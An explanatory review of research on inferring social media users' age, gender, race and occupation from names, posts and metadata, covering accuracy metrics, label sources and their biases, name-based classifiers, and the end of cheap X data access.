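# Inferring the age, gender and occupation of social media users from their language and metadata

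## The task and how success is measured

Demographic inference from social media means estimating facts about an account's owner, such as age, gender or occupation, from what the account shows. Computer scientists call such a fact a latent attribute, meaning one that the person has but that is not stated in the data. Most research concerns Twitter, now X, where many owners state neither their age nor their job and where outsiders could for years collect posts cheaply and in bulk.

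Papers differ in what they call "latent". Work on Twitter mostly uses the word for anything the user has not stated. Pan and Ding (2018), in *Automatically Infer Human Traits and Behavior from Social Media Data*, reserve it for traits such as personality that normally take a psychometric test to measure. They class age and gender as "explicit" because researchers can collect them easily from a platform.

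Social scientists want these estimates because Twitter users are not representative of any country's population. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, point out that users in the UK are younger and more often male than the population. A researcher who knows the age and gender of the accounts in a sample can reweight it to correct for such differences. Advertisers want to reach a particular age group or gender, and Preoţiuc-Pietro, Lampos and Aletras (2015), in *An analysis of the user occupational class through Twitter content*, add recruiting companies looking for candidates. *Celebrity Profiling on Short Urdu Text using Twitter Followers' Feed* (2025) describes a forensic use, in which investigators find the age of an unknown author and narrow their search for suspects by gender.

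Platforms, which also estimate age for their own age checks, have far more data to work with than outsiders do. *Conf-Profile* (2025) contains a prompt that asks a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, for a user's age, gender, occupation and life stage, each with a confidence score. The input includes key phrases from what the user has watched and searched for. The accuracy needed depends on the use, because a wrong guess does an advertiser very little harm, but an investigator who acts on one may harm somebody.

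### What an observer can see

The evidence on an X account includes its posts and its profile. *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (Burger, Henderson and colleagues, 2011) listed the profile's free-text fields as screen name, full name, location, web link and description. Only the screen name was compulsory, and users could change any field at any time. They could also enter a made-up full name, such as "King of Pittsburgh". The profile had no field for gender or age.

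Some users give this information in their profile descriptions anyway. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues read the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen accounts that posted mostly in English and found that 20 percent mentioned a job, while 12.2 percent had no description. Descriptions were about as common in *Polarization by Default* (2026), an audit of how LLMs select posts for a feed, where 254 of the 279 X authors in the sample had written one.

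Counts and times, together with the profile fields, make up the metadata, which is all the data around a post or account other than the post's text. Preoţiuc-Pietro's group computed 18 numbers for each user, including followers, accounts followed, the ratio between the two, posts per day, and the proportion of posts that contained a link or a hashtag. The last kind of evidence is the follow graph, the record of who follows whom. Every link leads to another account with its own posts and profile, so the evidence about a person includes a good deal that the person did not write.

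### From labelled users to a tested classifier

In *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) reviewed 91 studies, 75 of which used supervised machine learning, where a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answers. The procedure hardly varies, and the work of Burger and colleagues on gender illustrates every step.

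"Discriminating Gender on Twitter" took its gender labels from the blogs that many Twitter users linked to. Several blog sites made authors pick their gender from a menu, and these choices provided labels for about 184,000 Twitter accounts. The rest of the study treats the labels as correct, though some may be wrong.

Next they represented each user as a set of features, or measurable inputs. Each feature recorded only whether a given n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive characters or words, occurred in a given field. For example, one feature is whether "Joh" occurs in the screen name, and another is whether the word "love" occurs in the tweets. After they dropped features that fewer than three users exhibited, 15.6 million remained.

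A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign users to categories. Burger's group tried several and chose a version of an algorithm called Winnow. It gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features a user has, and uses the total to predict "female" or "male". It trains on one user at a time, and after each wrong prediction it multiplies the weights of that user's features up or down. It handled huge numbers of irrelevant features well and trained in under seven minutes on a task that took a support vector machine, the standard method of the time, over fifteen hours.

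The last step is to test the classifier on users whose data was not used to build it. The group had split its accounts into 146,925 for training, 18,380 for development (choosing settings and comparing versions) and 18,424 for a final test, which they did not use until the end. They split by user, so that all of one person's tweets were in the same set. Otherwise a classifier could score well by recognizing the habits of individual users, which would not help it classify other people.

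Test users are kept separate from training users because only accuracy on the test users shows how well the method would do on a new account. With all four fields the classifier used (tweets, full name, screen name and description), it labelled 98.6 percent of training users correctly and 91.8 percent of test users. Names contain so many near-unique strings that a program can more or less memorise the people it trained on. With tweets alone, the figures were 77.9 and 74.5 percent.

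### Reading the scores

Those percentages are accuracy, the share of users whom the classifier puts in the right category. Accuracy is meaningful only when compared with what a program could score without looking at the evidence. Women made up 54.3 percent of Burger's test set, so the 74.5 percent accuracy should be compared with the 54.3 percent that a program would have scored by always answering "female".

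The baseline can be high even with many categories. Preoţiuc-Pietro's group sorted users into nine occupational classes, where random guessing would be right about 11 percent of the time. Predictions from 18 account statistics were at best 34.2 percent accurate, slightly below the 34.4 percent achievable by assigning every user to the largest class, professional occupations.

Accuracy can be very misleading when one category is rare. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 accounts, 100 belonging to teenagers and 900 to adults, a program that always answers "adult" is 90 percent accurate but finds no teenagers. A classifier that flags 120 accounts as teenage, and is right about 60 of them, finds 60 of the 100 teenagers. It also labels 840 adults correctly, so its accuracy is the same 90 percent.

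Two other measures, precision and recall, distinguish them. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are teenage (60 out of 120, or 50 percent). Recall is the share of teenage accounts that the classifier flagged (60 out of 100, or 60 percent). Many studies combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.55 here. Cesare and colleagues recommend reporting such measures alongside accuracy whenever the categories are unequal in size. Accuracy was nonetheless the most common measure in the studies they reviewed, and nine of the gender methods came with no performance figure.

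Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of a population that has the attribute. In the invented test set, 10 percent of the accounts belong to teenagers. Suppose the same classifier is applied to 1,000 accounts, of which only 20 belong to teenagers. If it still catches 60 percent of teenagers and wrongly flags one adult in fifteen, it will flag 12 teenagers and about 65 adults, and precision will fall from 50 percent to about 16 percent. This matters in practice because test sets seldom have the same make-up as the population where the method will be used. For example, Preoţiuc-Pietro's group retrieved up to 200 accounts for each job title, so the sizes of their nine classes partly reflect the search and are weak evidence of how common each kind of worker is on Twitter.

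When programs predict age as a number, studies usually measure success by the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between predicted and true age, whether the guess is too high or too low. If three of the invented users are 16, 35 and 60 and the program outputs 19, 33 and 50, the errors are 3, 2 and 10 years and the mean is 5. As a baseline, answering 35 for everyone would give a mean error of almost 15 years. An average of 5 can still hide a ten-year error for the oldest person. Some studies instead report the correlation between predicted and true age, which has a more serious weakness because it would stay the same if every prediction were ten years too high.

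Success is also harder to measure when a method can decline to answer. *Polarization by Default* used two LLMs to label each author and recorded "unknown" unless both gave the same label. This rule reduces false positives, but it leaves fewer users to score, and probably the easier ones. The models' average agreement rate was 0.79 with profile descriptions and 0.70 without. Agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake.

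### Why scores from different tasks do not line up

Whether gender appears easier to infer from tweets than occupation depends on how the results are compared. Burger's gender classifier was 74.5 percent accurate, while the occupation classifier from Preoţiuc-Pietro's group reached 52.7 percent with its best text features. The gap nearly closes when each result is measured as a gain over its baseline, 20.2 percentage points for gender and 18.3 for occupation. Gender is well ahead in the share of baseline errors removed, 44 percent to 28, but occupation is ahead when accuracy is divided by the baseline, 1.53 to 1.37. These calculations are all correct but measure different things, and none of them adjusts for the differences in users, labels and amount of text between the two studies.

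The number of categories itself affects scores. Across the age studies in Cesare's review, the average F1 score was 0.91 with two age bands, 0.73 with three and 0.71 with four. With more bands, more people are close to a boundary, where they are easier to misclassify. Under ordinary accuracy, placing a 29-year-old among people in their thirties counts as just as wrong as placing them among children.

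Even two tasks that both use four age bands may differ greatly. Wang and colleagues (2019) used 18 and under, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, and 40 and over. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) used 13 to 18, 19 to 24, 25 to 64, and over 64. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old are in the same band in the 2025 scheme but two bands apart in the 2019 scheme. The 25 to 64 band is so wide that a model could score very well on many samples of adults by always choosing it.

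Human performance roughly indicates how hard a task is. Burger's group showed paid workers all of a user's tweets and asked for the author's gender. The average worker was right 68.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.5 percent for the classifier on the same development users. Wang's group had annotators judge profiles in 32 languages and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The mean was 0.81 for gender and 0.57 for age band. Given how often people disagree about age, lower machine scores for it are unsurprising, and some of the labels are probably wrong.

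### How the field developed

Researchers started with blogs in the 2000s, since blog profiles often stated the author's gender and age next to the text. Twitter studies followed from 2010, at first with hand-labelled samples of a few hundred users, and by 2017 Twitter accounted for 57 of the 91 studies in Cesare's review. Most of these fed word counts, names or account statistics to fairly simple classifiers. Neural networks then automated much of the choice of features. M3, a 2019 system from Wang's group, combined the profile picture with the user's names and description. LLMs can make the training step unnecessary. In the 2025 web-browsing experiment, researchers gave a model only an account's handle or link and asked it to choose a gender or age band from a list. The scores from 2011 and 2015 therefore come from older methods, but the ways of judging them still apply.

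*A Review of Inferring Latent Attributes from Twitter* (Ludu, 2016) covers a small sample of work from Twitter's early years. The review is loosely put together. Ludu reports reviewing 11 articles but describes eight, two of them by a P. S. Ludu, and gives the period as 2011 to 2013 in the abstract and 2011 to 2015 in the method section. It is still useful for showing what researchers were trying. Six of the eight papers deal with gender, and political leaning is the other common subject. Age gets some attention and occupation none. But the papers already use nearly all the field's sources of evidence: first names, descriptions, wording, retweets, the averaged features of a user's friends and followers, and the celebrities a user follows. One paper, by Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, grouped users by writing style instead of starting from two genders.

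The review also shows how easily scores get misreported. Ludu says in one place that a paper on first names increased accuracy by 20 percent, and in another that the same paper increased it by 4 percent. Cesare's group reports that accuracy in that study rose from 0.83 to 0.87, an increase of 4 percentage points. That increase cut errors by almost a quarter, so the 20 percent figure may be a muddled version of the same result.

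### The end of cheap data

Pan and Ding note that Twitter dominated this research mainly because its API, through which programs request data, was easy to use. Burger's group began sampling about 400,000 tweets a day in April 2009 and eventually collected 213 million. *Twitter confirms*, published by Computing, reports that a later free programme let qualified academics retrieve 10 million tweets a month and search the full archive.

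That arrangement ended in February 2023, after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Nieman Lab put the new Enterprise plans at $42,000 to $210,000 a month, and calculated that the most expensive would cost about 400 times as much as an earlier low-cost feed and supply 80 percent fewer tweets. By December, a survey had found that more than 100 research projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023).

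In April 2026 X replaced its flat API plans of $200 and $5,000 with payment per use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). Developers who pay per use can make at most 3 million post reads a month. At that rate, it would take four months to collect the 10.8 million tweets used in the 2015 occupation study and about six years to collect Burger's corpus.

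European law may restore some of researchers' access to X's data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in part because X's terms barred scraping, the automated copying of public pages, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The United States has joined the legal effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. X has promised eligible researchers free access to public data and an end to the contractual ban on scraping. It has six months from July 2026 to make these changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), although the advisory board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient.

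Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, doubt that X's promise resolves much about data access. X has promised to supply "appropriate volumes" of data but has not defined the phrase, and it could still block scrapers by technical means after lifting its contractual ban on scraping. The access provision is also meant for research into the risks that large platforms pose to society, so a study that aims only to guess ages more accurately might not qualify.

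## Where the labels for training and testing come from

X profiles do not record age or gender, so researchers have to get labels from other sources, each of which introduces its own errors. A classifier learns from any wrong labels in its training data, and wrong labels in the test data distort its measured accuracy.

*Detection of User Demographics on Social Media* (Cesare, Grant and Nsoesie, 2017), an earlier and smaller version of the review by Cesare's group, covered 60 studies published from 2006 to 2016. Of these, 47 predicted gender, 29 predicted age and 12 predicted race or ethnicity. According to the review's table, about two-thirds used the text of posts and about a third used names. Others used pictures, profile colours, locations or the accounts a user followed.

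Reported performance was highest for gender, with precision, recall or F1 scores above 0.9 in some studies. For race, three studies had best F1 scores of roughly 0.70 to 0.76, and two reported accuracy between 0.78 and 0.84. The review gives no range for age, but reports that age was harder to predict than gender and that some studies predicted only broad categories, such as whether a user was over 25.

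The labels behind these scores came from users' own statements, hand coding of profiles, paid crowd workers, face-recognition software and lists of names. Eleven of the 60 studies mainly matched names or descriptions to reference data such as census lists. Cesare and colleagues point out that such studies cannot reliably assess their accuracy because they lack true values for individual users. Even the scores above 0.9 measure only agreement with the study's own labels.

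### Guesses by annotators

The most direct way to label users is to have people judge their accounts. For *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), four trained annotators labelled 263 X users by age, gender and race. They left out anyone whose age was missing or uncertain. This keeps doubtful labels out of the test, but it probably also removes many of the users who are hardest for a program to classify.

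Language models now do some of the labelling. In *Polarization by Default*, two models labelled authors and had up to three rounds to agree, with 15 more posts in each round. Without profile descriptions, they could settle whether an author belonged to a minority in only about 30 percent of cases.

An annotator's label also records how a person comes across, which may differ from how the person would describe themselves. Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, measured this difference for 2,607 users from Burger's data, whose gender labels came from linked profiles, and 826 users who had given their year of birth in a survey. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, saw 20 tweets by one user and guessed either the user's gender or exact age. Nine workers judged each user, at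 two cents a guess. One task in ten contained tweets that gave the answer away, and the researchers excluded the 28 workers who got these wrong twice.

A single worker's guess about gender was right 75.7 percent of the time, and the majority of nine guesses was right for 85.8 percent of users. Nearly all of that gain came from the first five guesses. This is consistent with workers sharing some of their mistakes, since pooling guesses only removes errors that differ between workers.

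The shared mistakes followed stereotypes. Workers exaggerated associations that do exist in the data, treating tweets about sport, politics, business and technology as too strong a sign of a male author, and tweets about feelings, shopping, housework and beauty as too strong a sign of a female author. They also took men for women more often than women for men.

Age was harder to guess. Single guesses were wrong by 7.31 years on average, only a little better than the 8.61-year error from assigning everyone the sample's mean age. Averaging nine guesses reduced the error to 6.05 years. The workers underestimated age, especially for older users, and they took angry tweets as a sign of youth although anger had almost no correlation with real age.

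Flekova and colleagues then trained the same kind of classifier twice on the 2,607 users, once with the workers' majority guesses as labels and once with the genders the users had stated. They tested both versions on 11,196 other users. Accuracy was 83.4 percent with guessed labels and 85.3 percent with stated ones, a small loss that mostly affected men. The version trained on guesses recognized 79 percent of the men, compared with 86 percent for the other. Men made up 47.4 percent of the test users. The version trained on guesses estimated their share at 44.1 percent and the other at 48.3 percent, so using guessed labels more than tripled the error in this estimate.

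For some purposes, the perceived attribute is the right one to measure. In a study of how strangers treat women online, for example, who looks like a woman to strangers may matter more than who identifies as one. But perceived and self-reported attributes should not be presented as interchangeable. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer science faculty, tuned its perceived and name-based labels to match survey answers as closely as possible, but still describes them as social signals that do not establish how any individual identifies. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, which used an online guessing game, also argues for treating age and gender as social variables.

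### Self-descriptions found by patterns

Many users describe themselves in their profiles, and a program can search millions of profiles for phrases such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy". In *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020) searched eight years of profile descriptions for ten racial terms and found 2.67 million users. Many of the matches had nothing to do with race, like "black sheep" or a list of colours, so the group scored each description by how close the racial term was to words that often occur in real self-reports. "Black farmer", for example, scores higher than "Black beans farmer".

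Among the high-scoring matches, 76.7 percent were real self-reports. Further filters removed descriptions with other colour words, plurals such as "white people", any of 286 stock phrases, or terms in quotation marks. These filters raised the figure to 86.8 percent but left only 228,000 users.

Labels with this many errors can still be good enough for training. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested their classifiers on people who had stated their race in a survey. The test set had equal numbers from four groups, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. One classifier trained on crowd workers' labels scored 43.7 percent. Adding 31,000 users with pattern-based labels to the training data raised this to 52.6 percent. Such labels are much worse for testing. If 13 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier will score 87 percent.

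The method also works for gender. In *Simple Queries as Distant Labels for Predicting Gender on Twitter*, Emmery, Chrupała and Daelemans found that labels from simple searches produced classifiers about as good as those trained on hand-annotated users. In *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit* (2025), Cinus, Monti and colleagues collected more than 850,000 self-declarations of age, gender and party from Reddit, mostly by looking for codes such as "F27" or "20M" next to "I" or "my". They converted ages into years of birth, which do not go out of date. They also removed the roughly 4 percent of users who contradicted themselves, though someone who always gives the same false age would pass this check.

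Labels of this kind can leak into the features. If researchers label a user as 30 because of a tweet about turning 30, and then give the classifier all of the user's tweets, it can score well just by finding that tweet. This will not help it with users who never mention their age. To prevent such leaks, *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* left out posts about birthdays. Cinus and colleagues instead took their features from the forums in which a person had written. Some leakage may remain even then, because the comment containing the declaration also counts as activity in its forum.

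People who disclose an attribute differ from people who do not, which is a more serious problem because filtering the text cannot fix it. The clearest evidence comes from research on politics. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) found that methods with a reported accuracy of over 90 percent correctly classified barely 65 percent of ordinary users, who rarely discuss politics. Earlier tests had used people whose political views were unusually easy to identify.

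I would not expect a drop of that size for gender, which affects how people write even when they are not writing about it.

Age and occupation labels are closer to political labels in this respect. Cesare and colleagues note that posts mentioning a birthday may come mostly from teenagers and people reaching a milestone birthday. Labels taken from job titles cover only users who state their job.

Disclosers also behave differently on the platform. Between 49 and 56 percent of the users in Wood-Doughty's filtered set, depending on the group, had turned on location tagging, compared with 33 percent in a random sample of a million users. Bots and spam accounts in the random sample may explain part of the difference. The random sample comes from *How Does Twitter User Behavior Vary Across Demographic Groups?*, by Wood-Doughty, Smith and colleagues, which found that demographic groups use Twitter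 in different ways. A rule that looks neutral, such as requiring 100 tweets per user, can therefore exclude more people from one group than from another.

### Matching accounts to outside records

Some researchers get labels from outside the platform. Burger's group used blogs that users linked to, and others have used data on the audiences of websites. Barberá (2016), in *Less is more*, used voter registration files from 15 US states, which gave him age, gender, party and, in two of the states, race.

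He used the locations attached to 1.1 billion tweets to work out each American user's county and postal code. He matched an account to a voter only if the first name, last name, county and state were identical and no other voter or account fitted. Where several people in a county shared a name, he tried again within the postal code. He matched 233,132 of the 1.76 million Twitter users in the 15 states, or 13.2 percent. He used the names only for matching and trained the classifiers on tweets, emoji, profile descriptions and followed accounts, so the label could not leak through the name.

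The rule is strict, but it can still match an unregistered user to the wrong person if exactly one registered voter in the county has the same name. It also leaves out everyone who uses a pseudonym, is not registered or never tags a location. Barberá suspects that it favours minority groups, whose names are less common and so more often unique.

He checked how much this selection matters. The classifier that used followed accounts was 85 percent accurate for gender on matched voters it had not seen and 73 percent accurate on a random sample of US users. For users aged 40 or over, precision fell from 63 to 12 percent.

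Those figures probably overstate the damage for age. Crowd workers labeled the random sample by looking at names and profile pictures. They put only 9 percent of users at 40 or over, whereas 37 percent of the matched voters were that old. Twitter users in general may well be younger than matched voters. But if these workers guessed too low for older people, as Flekova's did, some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were errors in the labels.

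### Asking the users

Surveys give the most accurate labels for how people describe themselves. In *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) paid US participants three dollars each to state their race, gender, age, education and income and to give a Twitter handle with more than 100 tweets. After payment, they asked participants whether the handle was their own, and removed 22 people who admitted it was not, along with ten celebrity accounts.

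The main analysis covered 3,937 people, of whom 3,182 were white and only 140 Asian, partly because one part of the survey accepted only white participants. The researchers also dropped 153 multiracial people and 40 who chose "other", because the groups were small and mixed. The sample was also limited to people who had agreed to share a handle. Surveys are expensive too. At three dollars a person, labels for as many users as Barberá matched would cost about $700,000.

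The survey is mainly useful for checking labels that are easier to collect. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar trained a classifier on 26,009 users, with labels derived from census figures for the places those users tweeted from. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier averaged 0.970 on users from its own data set, but on the survey participants it scored 0.73 for African Americans and between 0.56 and 0.65 for the other three groups. The first test was easy because it included only users whose tweets mostly had a very high score for one group. Using census-based labels also means assuming that people tweet from home and resemble their neighbours.

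A classifier trained on words from the survey participants' own tweets scored between 0.71 and 0.87, with far fewer users. Training on annotators' labels instead gave scores about 0.02 lower on average. Some of the survey's advantage may come from training and testing on people recruited in the same way, so Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar's results are stronger evidence against the census-based labels than against the annotators' labels.

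Researchers can be certain of the labels if they invent the users. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* combined existing survey data with dummy accounts, each assigned a demographic profile. A third of the accounts had a generated picture and a biography to match the profile, a third had only the biography, and a third had only the picture. The researchers made the pictures and biographies to fit the labels, so a model may score well only because it relies on the same stereotypes they used.

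Labelled data sets from any source shrink over time because researchers can usually share only account IDs, and some users later delete their accounts or make them private. When Wood-Doughty's group tried to download three older data sets in 2019, 60 percent of the users were missing from one, 36.5 percent from another and 4.7 percent from the third.

### Accounts that are not people

An organisation's account, such as a bakery's, has no age or gender, but a classifier that can only output "female" or "male" will still assign it a gender. A search for job titles might also label the bakery as a baker. In *Organizations are Users Too*, McCorriston, Jurgens and Ruths (2015) estimated how common organisations' accounts are by drawing random account numbers. They kept accounts with at least 100 tweets and an English description, and asked three crowd workers whether each belonged to a person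 or an organisation. All three workers agreed on 20,273 accounts (90.7 percent), of which 9.4 percent were organisations.

Organisations produced only 5.4 percent of the tweets but had many more followers on average than people did, so they distort studies of networks more than studies of wording.

The group also built a classifier to remove organisation accounts. Trained on all the labelled accounts, it was 95.5 percent accurate, though labelling every account personal would have been 90.6 percent accurate. It correctly identified 98.6 percent of people but only 66 percent of organisations. In a sample of 1,000 accounts that included 94 organisations, it would miss about 32 organisations and wrongly discard about 13 people. A second version, trained on equal numbers of people and organisations, correctly identified 89.4 percent of organisations and 88.2 percent of people. In the same sample,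 it would miss about 10 organisations but discard about 107 people. The second version is therefore better for excluding organisations, unless keeping as many people as possible matters more.

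## Names, profile fields and pictures

A first name is often the quickest clue to gender, because most common names belong overwhelmingly to either women or men. It requires no posts, so researchers can use it even for an account they have seen only once.

### From a first name to a probability

The usual starting point is a list of how many girls and boys received each name. The US Social Security Administration's *Baby Names from Social Security Card Applications* gives these counts for every birth year since 1880. Dividing the number of girls with a name by the total number of children with it gives the probability that a person with that name is female. If 900 girls and 600 boys were named Robin (invented figures), that probability is 60 percent.

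That probability describes births, and a platform's users may be different. If 70 percent of them are men, the birth-record odds that Robin is a woman, 900 to 600 or 1.5, must be multiplied by 30/70. This gives odds of 0.64, or a 39 percent probability. The correction makes almost no difference for Emily or Mark, but it can reverse the guess for a name that men and women share.

Naming habits also change. *Jane, John … Leslie?* describes a method for measuring a name's association with gender in a particular time or place. This helps most when the person's approximate birth year is known, which is rare on X.

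Newer classifiers merge many lists of names. *Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (2025) used one that draws on 36 data sets from more than 150 countries to sort 2.9 million social media users into women and men. The classifier estimates each name's gender and each source's reliability together, giving more weight to the more reliable sources, without needing labels known to be correct.

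### Names that are not on the list

Knowles, Carroll and Dredze (2016), in *Demographer*, found that the US birth list covered only 31 percent of 526,256 different names from a sample of tweets. Their free tool, Demographer, therefore adds a classifier that guesses gender from spelling, to label names missing from the list. The classifier uses the whole name, the groups of up to four letters at its beginning and end, and whether its first and last letters are vowels. After training on Anna and Hannah, for example, it can guess that an unfamiliar name containing "anna" is female.

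With the classifier, coverage rose to 70 percent. The tool reads only Latin letters, which probably explains most of the remainder.

On names from Wikidata, a public database, the list alone covered 81 percent of names and was 93.4 percent accurate on those. The list and classifier together covered practically every name, with 90.4 percent accuracy. When the classifier was used alone and answered only when confident, accuracy rose to 99.2 percent, but coverage fell to 39 percent, and to 25 percent on a version of the test with equal numbers of women and men. The original test had more than four men for every woman, so the two coverage figures imply that the cautious classifier labelled roughly half of the men's names and almost none of the women's.

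Demographer's best F1 score on Twitter users was 90.8, but Knowles and colleagues defined F1 as the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage. With nearly full coverage, that score corresponds to an accuracy of about 83 percent.

Bergsma, Dredze and colleagues (2013), in *Broadly Improving User Classification via Communication-Based Name and Location Clustering on Twitter*, got more out of unfamiliar names by looking at who talks to whom. They collected 168 million users and 436 million pairs in which one user had mentioned the other. For every two first names, they compared how often people with those names were linked with how often this would happen by chance:

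PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of links that connect the two names, and P(a) and P(b) are the names' overall shares. A high value means that people called a and b talk to each other unusually often. Henriks, for instance, often talk to Fredriks and Anderses, and Courtneys to Taylors and Ashleys. The program then grouped names with similar patterns of contact into clusters and used each name's closeness to the nearest clusters as extra features. A classifier can then learn something about a rare name from the names of the people its bearers talk to.

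The clusters improved gender prediction from first and last names only slightly, from 89.5 to 90.2 percent accuracy. Bergsma and colleagues had almost 34,000 labelled users for this task, enough for the classifier to learn most of what spelling can reveal. The clusters helped far more when labels were scarce, raising accuracy from 75.6 to 88.0 percent in a test of whether a name was Indian, which had only 500 training examples.

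Screen names are harder because each must be unique, so users run words, names and numbers together. In *What Your Username Says About You*, Jaech and Ostendorf (2015) used a program that learns to split such strings into reusable pieces, such as "taylor", "swift" and "13". Fixed-length n-grams can mislead, since "guy" occurs inside the surname Nguyen and "miss" inside "mission". On usernames from the dating site OkCupid, half of them men's and half women's, predicting gender from the pieces gave an error rate of 25.8 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for n-grams.

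### What made Burger's classifier accurate

Burger's 2011 study best shows how much names contribute, because it tested each field separately on the same people. The group checked its blog-based labels by reading the Twitter descriptions of 1,000 users. Only 150 descriptions contained an obvious clue to gender, such as "mother to 3 boys". Of these 150 users, 136 had also stated a gender on their blog, and the blog and the description agreed in every case. Burger and colleagues acknowledge that this check would miss people who misstate their gender consistently. It also covers only people whose descriptions reveal their gender, 70 percent of whom were women.

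The learning algorithm was Balanced Winnow, which keeps two weights for every feature, one for each possible answer, and compares the totals. In a first trial using only the words in tweets, it was 74.0 percent accurate on the development users, compared with 71.8 percent for a support vector machine and 67.0 percent for naive Bayes, a simpler method that combines the probabilities of individual words.

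The group then trained it on different fields, with these results on the development users:

| Evidence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always "female") | 54.9 |
| One tweet | 67.8 |
| Description | 71.2 |
| All tweets | 75.5 |
| Screen name | 77.1 |
| Full name | 89.1 |
| Tweets and screen name | 81.4 |
| Tweets, screen name and description | 84.3 |
| All four fields | 92.0 |

The full name alone accounts for 34.2 of the 37.1 percentage points that the complete classifier gained over the baseline, although it supplied less than 3 percent of the features, while tweets supplied 86 percent. The 92 percent accuracy is therefore mostly a result about names, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that gender shows that clearly in how people write.

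Still, that comparison put tweets at a disadvantage, because Burger's users had only 22 each on average and accuracy rose with the number available. In *Predicting Twitter User Demographics from Names Alone*, Wood-Doughty, Andrews and colleagues (2018) collected up to 200 recent tweets from each of 58,046 of the same users. A classifier using the words in those tweets was 86.2 percent accurate, compared with 84.3 percent for their best neural network for names. Names are more accurate when there is little text, but a few hundred tweets can match them. Combining names and tweets gave 91.0 percent, which suggests that the two classifiers make errors on different people.

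Five crowd workers judged each development user from tweets alone, so the claim that the classifier outperformed people should rest on its 75.5 percent accuracy from tweets, not its 92.0 percent. The average worker was right 68.7 percent of the time, but that average gives equal weight to people who judged a handful of users and people who judged hundreds. Only 60.4 percent of all 91,900 answers were right, and a majority vote of the five workers was right 65.7 percent of the time. Fewer than 5 percent of the busiest workers beat the classifier.

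Some of those workers were probably careless. Flekova's group screened out careless workers and showed the rest only 20 tweets by each user from the same source. Single guesses were still about as accurate as Burger's 2011 classifier, and majority votes were about ten points more accurate. The samples differ, but the result makes it doubtful that the classifier was better than an attentive person at judging users from their tweets.

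People and programs perform about equally well on names. Bergsma's two expert annotators averaged 88.3 percent on 120 names each, while the program scored 90.2 percent on the full test set. That difference amounts to two or three names in 120.

### Where names fail

Many users give no real name. In *Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users*, Mislove, Lehmann and colleagues compared the names of US users with a list of common first names and, according to Cesare and colleagues, found a match for 64.2 percent. In *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter*, Mueller and Stumme (2016) report that an earlier method based on US census names could not score about two-thirds of users. A larger dictionary helps with foreign names but not with nicknames and invented names. For those, Mueller and Stumme used features of the name itself, such as its length and last letter.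 The rule that women's names end in a vowel and men's in a consonant holds for about 80 percent of German names but only about 60 percent of North American ones.

Missing names can also distort a count of women and men. Suppose that, among 500 men and 500 women, 70 percent of the men but half of the women use a recognisable first name. Matching names against the list will then identify 350 men and 250 women, and the population will look 58 percent male even though every label is right. Mislove's matched users were 71.8 percent male, while Burger's blog-linked users were 55 percent female. The two samples differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from who uses a real name. Knowles and colleagues say they do not know how made-up names are distributed across demographic groups.

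When women and men share a name, no program can tell them apart by the name alone. If 60 percent of the people with a name are women, the most accurate approach is to always answer "female", which is right 60 percent of the time. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, calculated a maximum accuracy of 79.7 percent for 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters. They deliberately included many ambiguous names, so the maximum for Chinese people in general may be higher.

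They also compared Genderize.io, a commercial service built on name counts, with LLMs. Genderize.io labelled 79.3 percent of the names and chose the majority gender for 70.4 percent of those. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was right for 85.1 percent of the names it labelled, but it labelled only 8.2 percent and answered "Unknown" for the rest. On the 735 names that both labelled, they tied at 85.4 percent, so Haiku's apparent advantage came from answering only the easy cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than Genderize.io on the names both labelled, at 87.7 percent against 80.9. Stronger models may label more names, but the ceiling applies to them too.

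Chinese names are hard to classify by gender partly because transliteration can remove the distinction. Gender Gap in Science's *Telling the gender from a name* (2018) lists this loss among the typical causes of error, along with names whose gender depends on the country. Jean, for example, is usually a man's name in French and a woman's in English. Specifying the country ought to help, but it also leaves the software fewer records to draw on. When Pipal and colleagues set Genderize.io to China, its accuracy on labelled names rose by 3.3 points, but its coverage fell from 79 to 50 percent.

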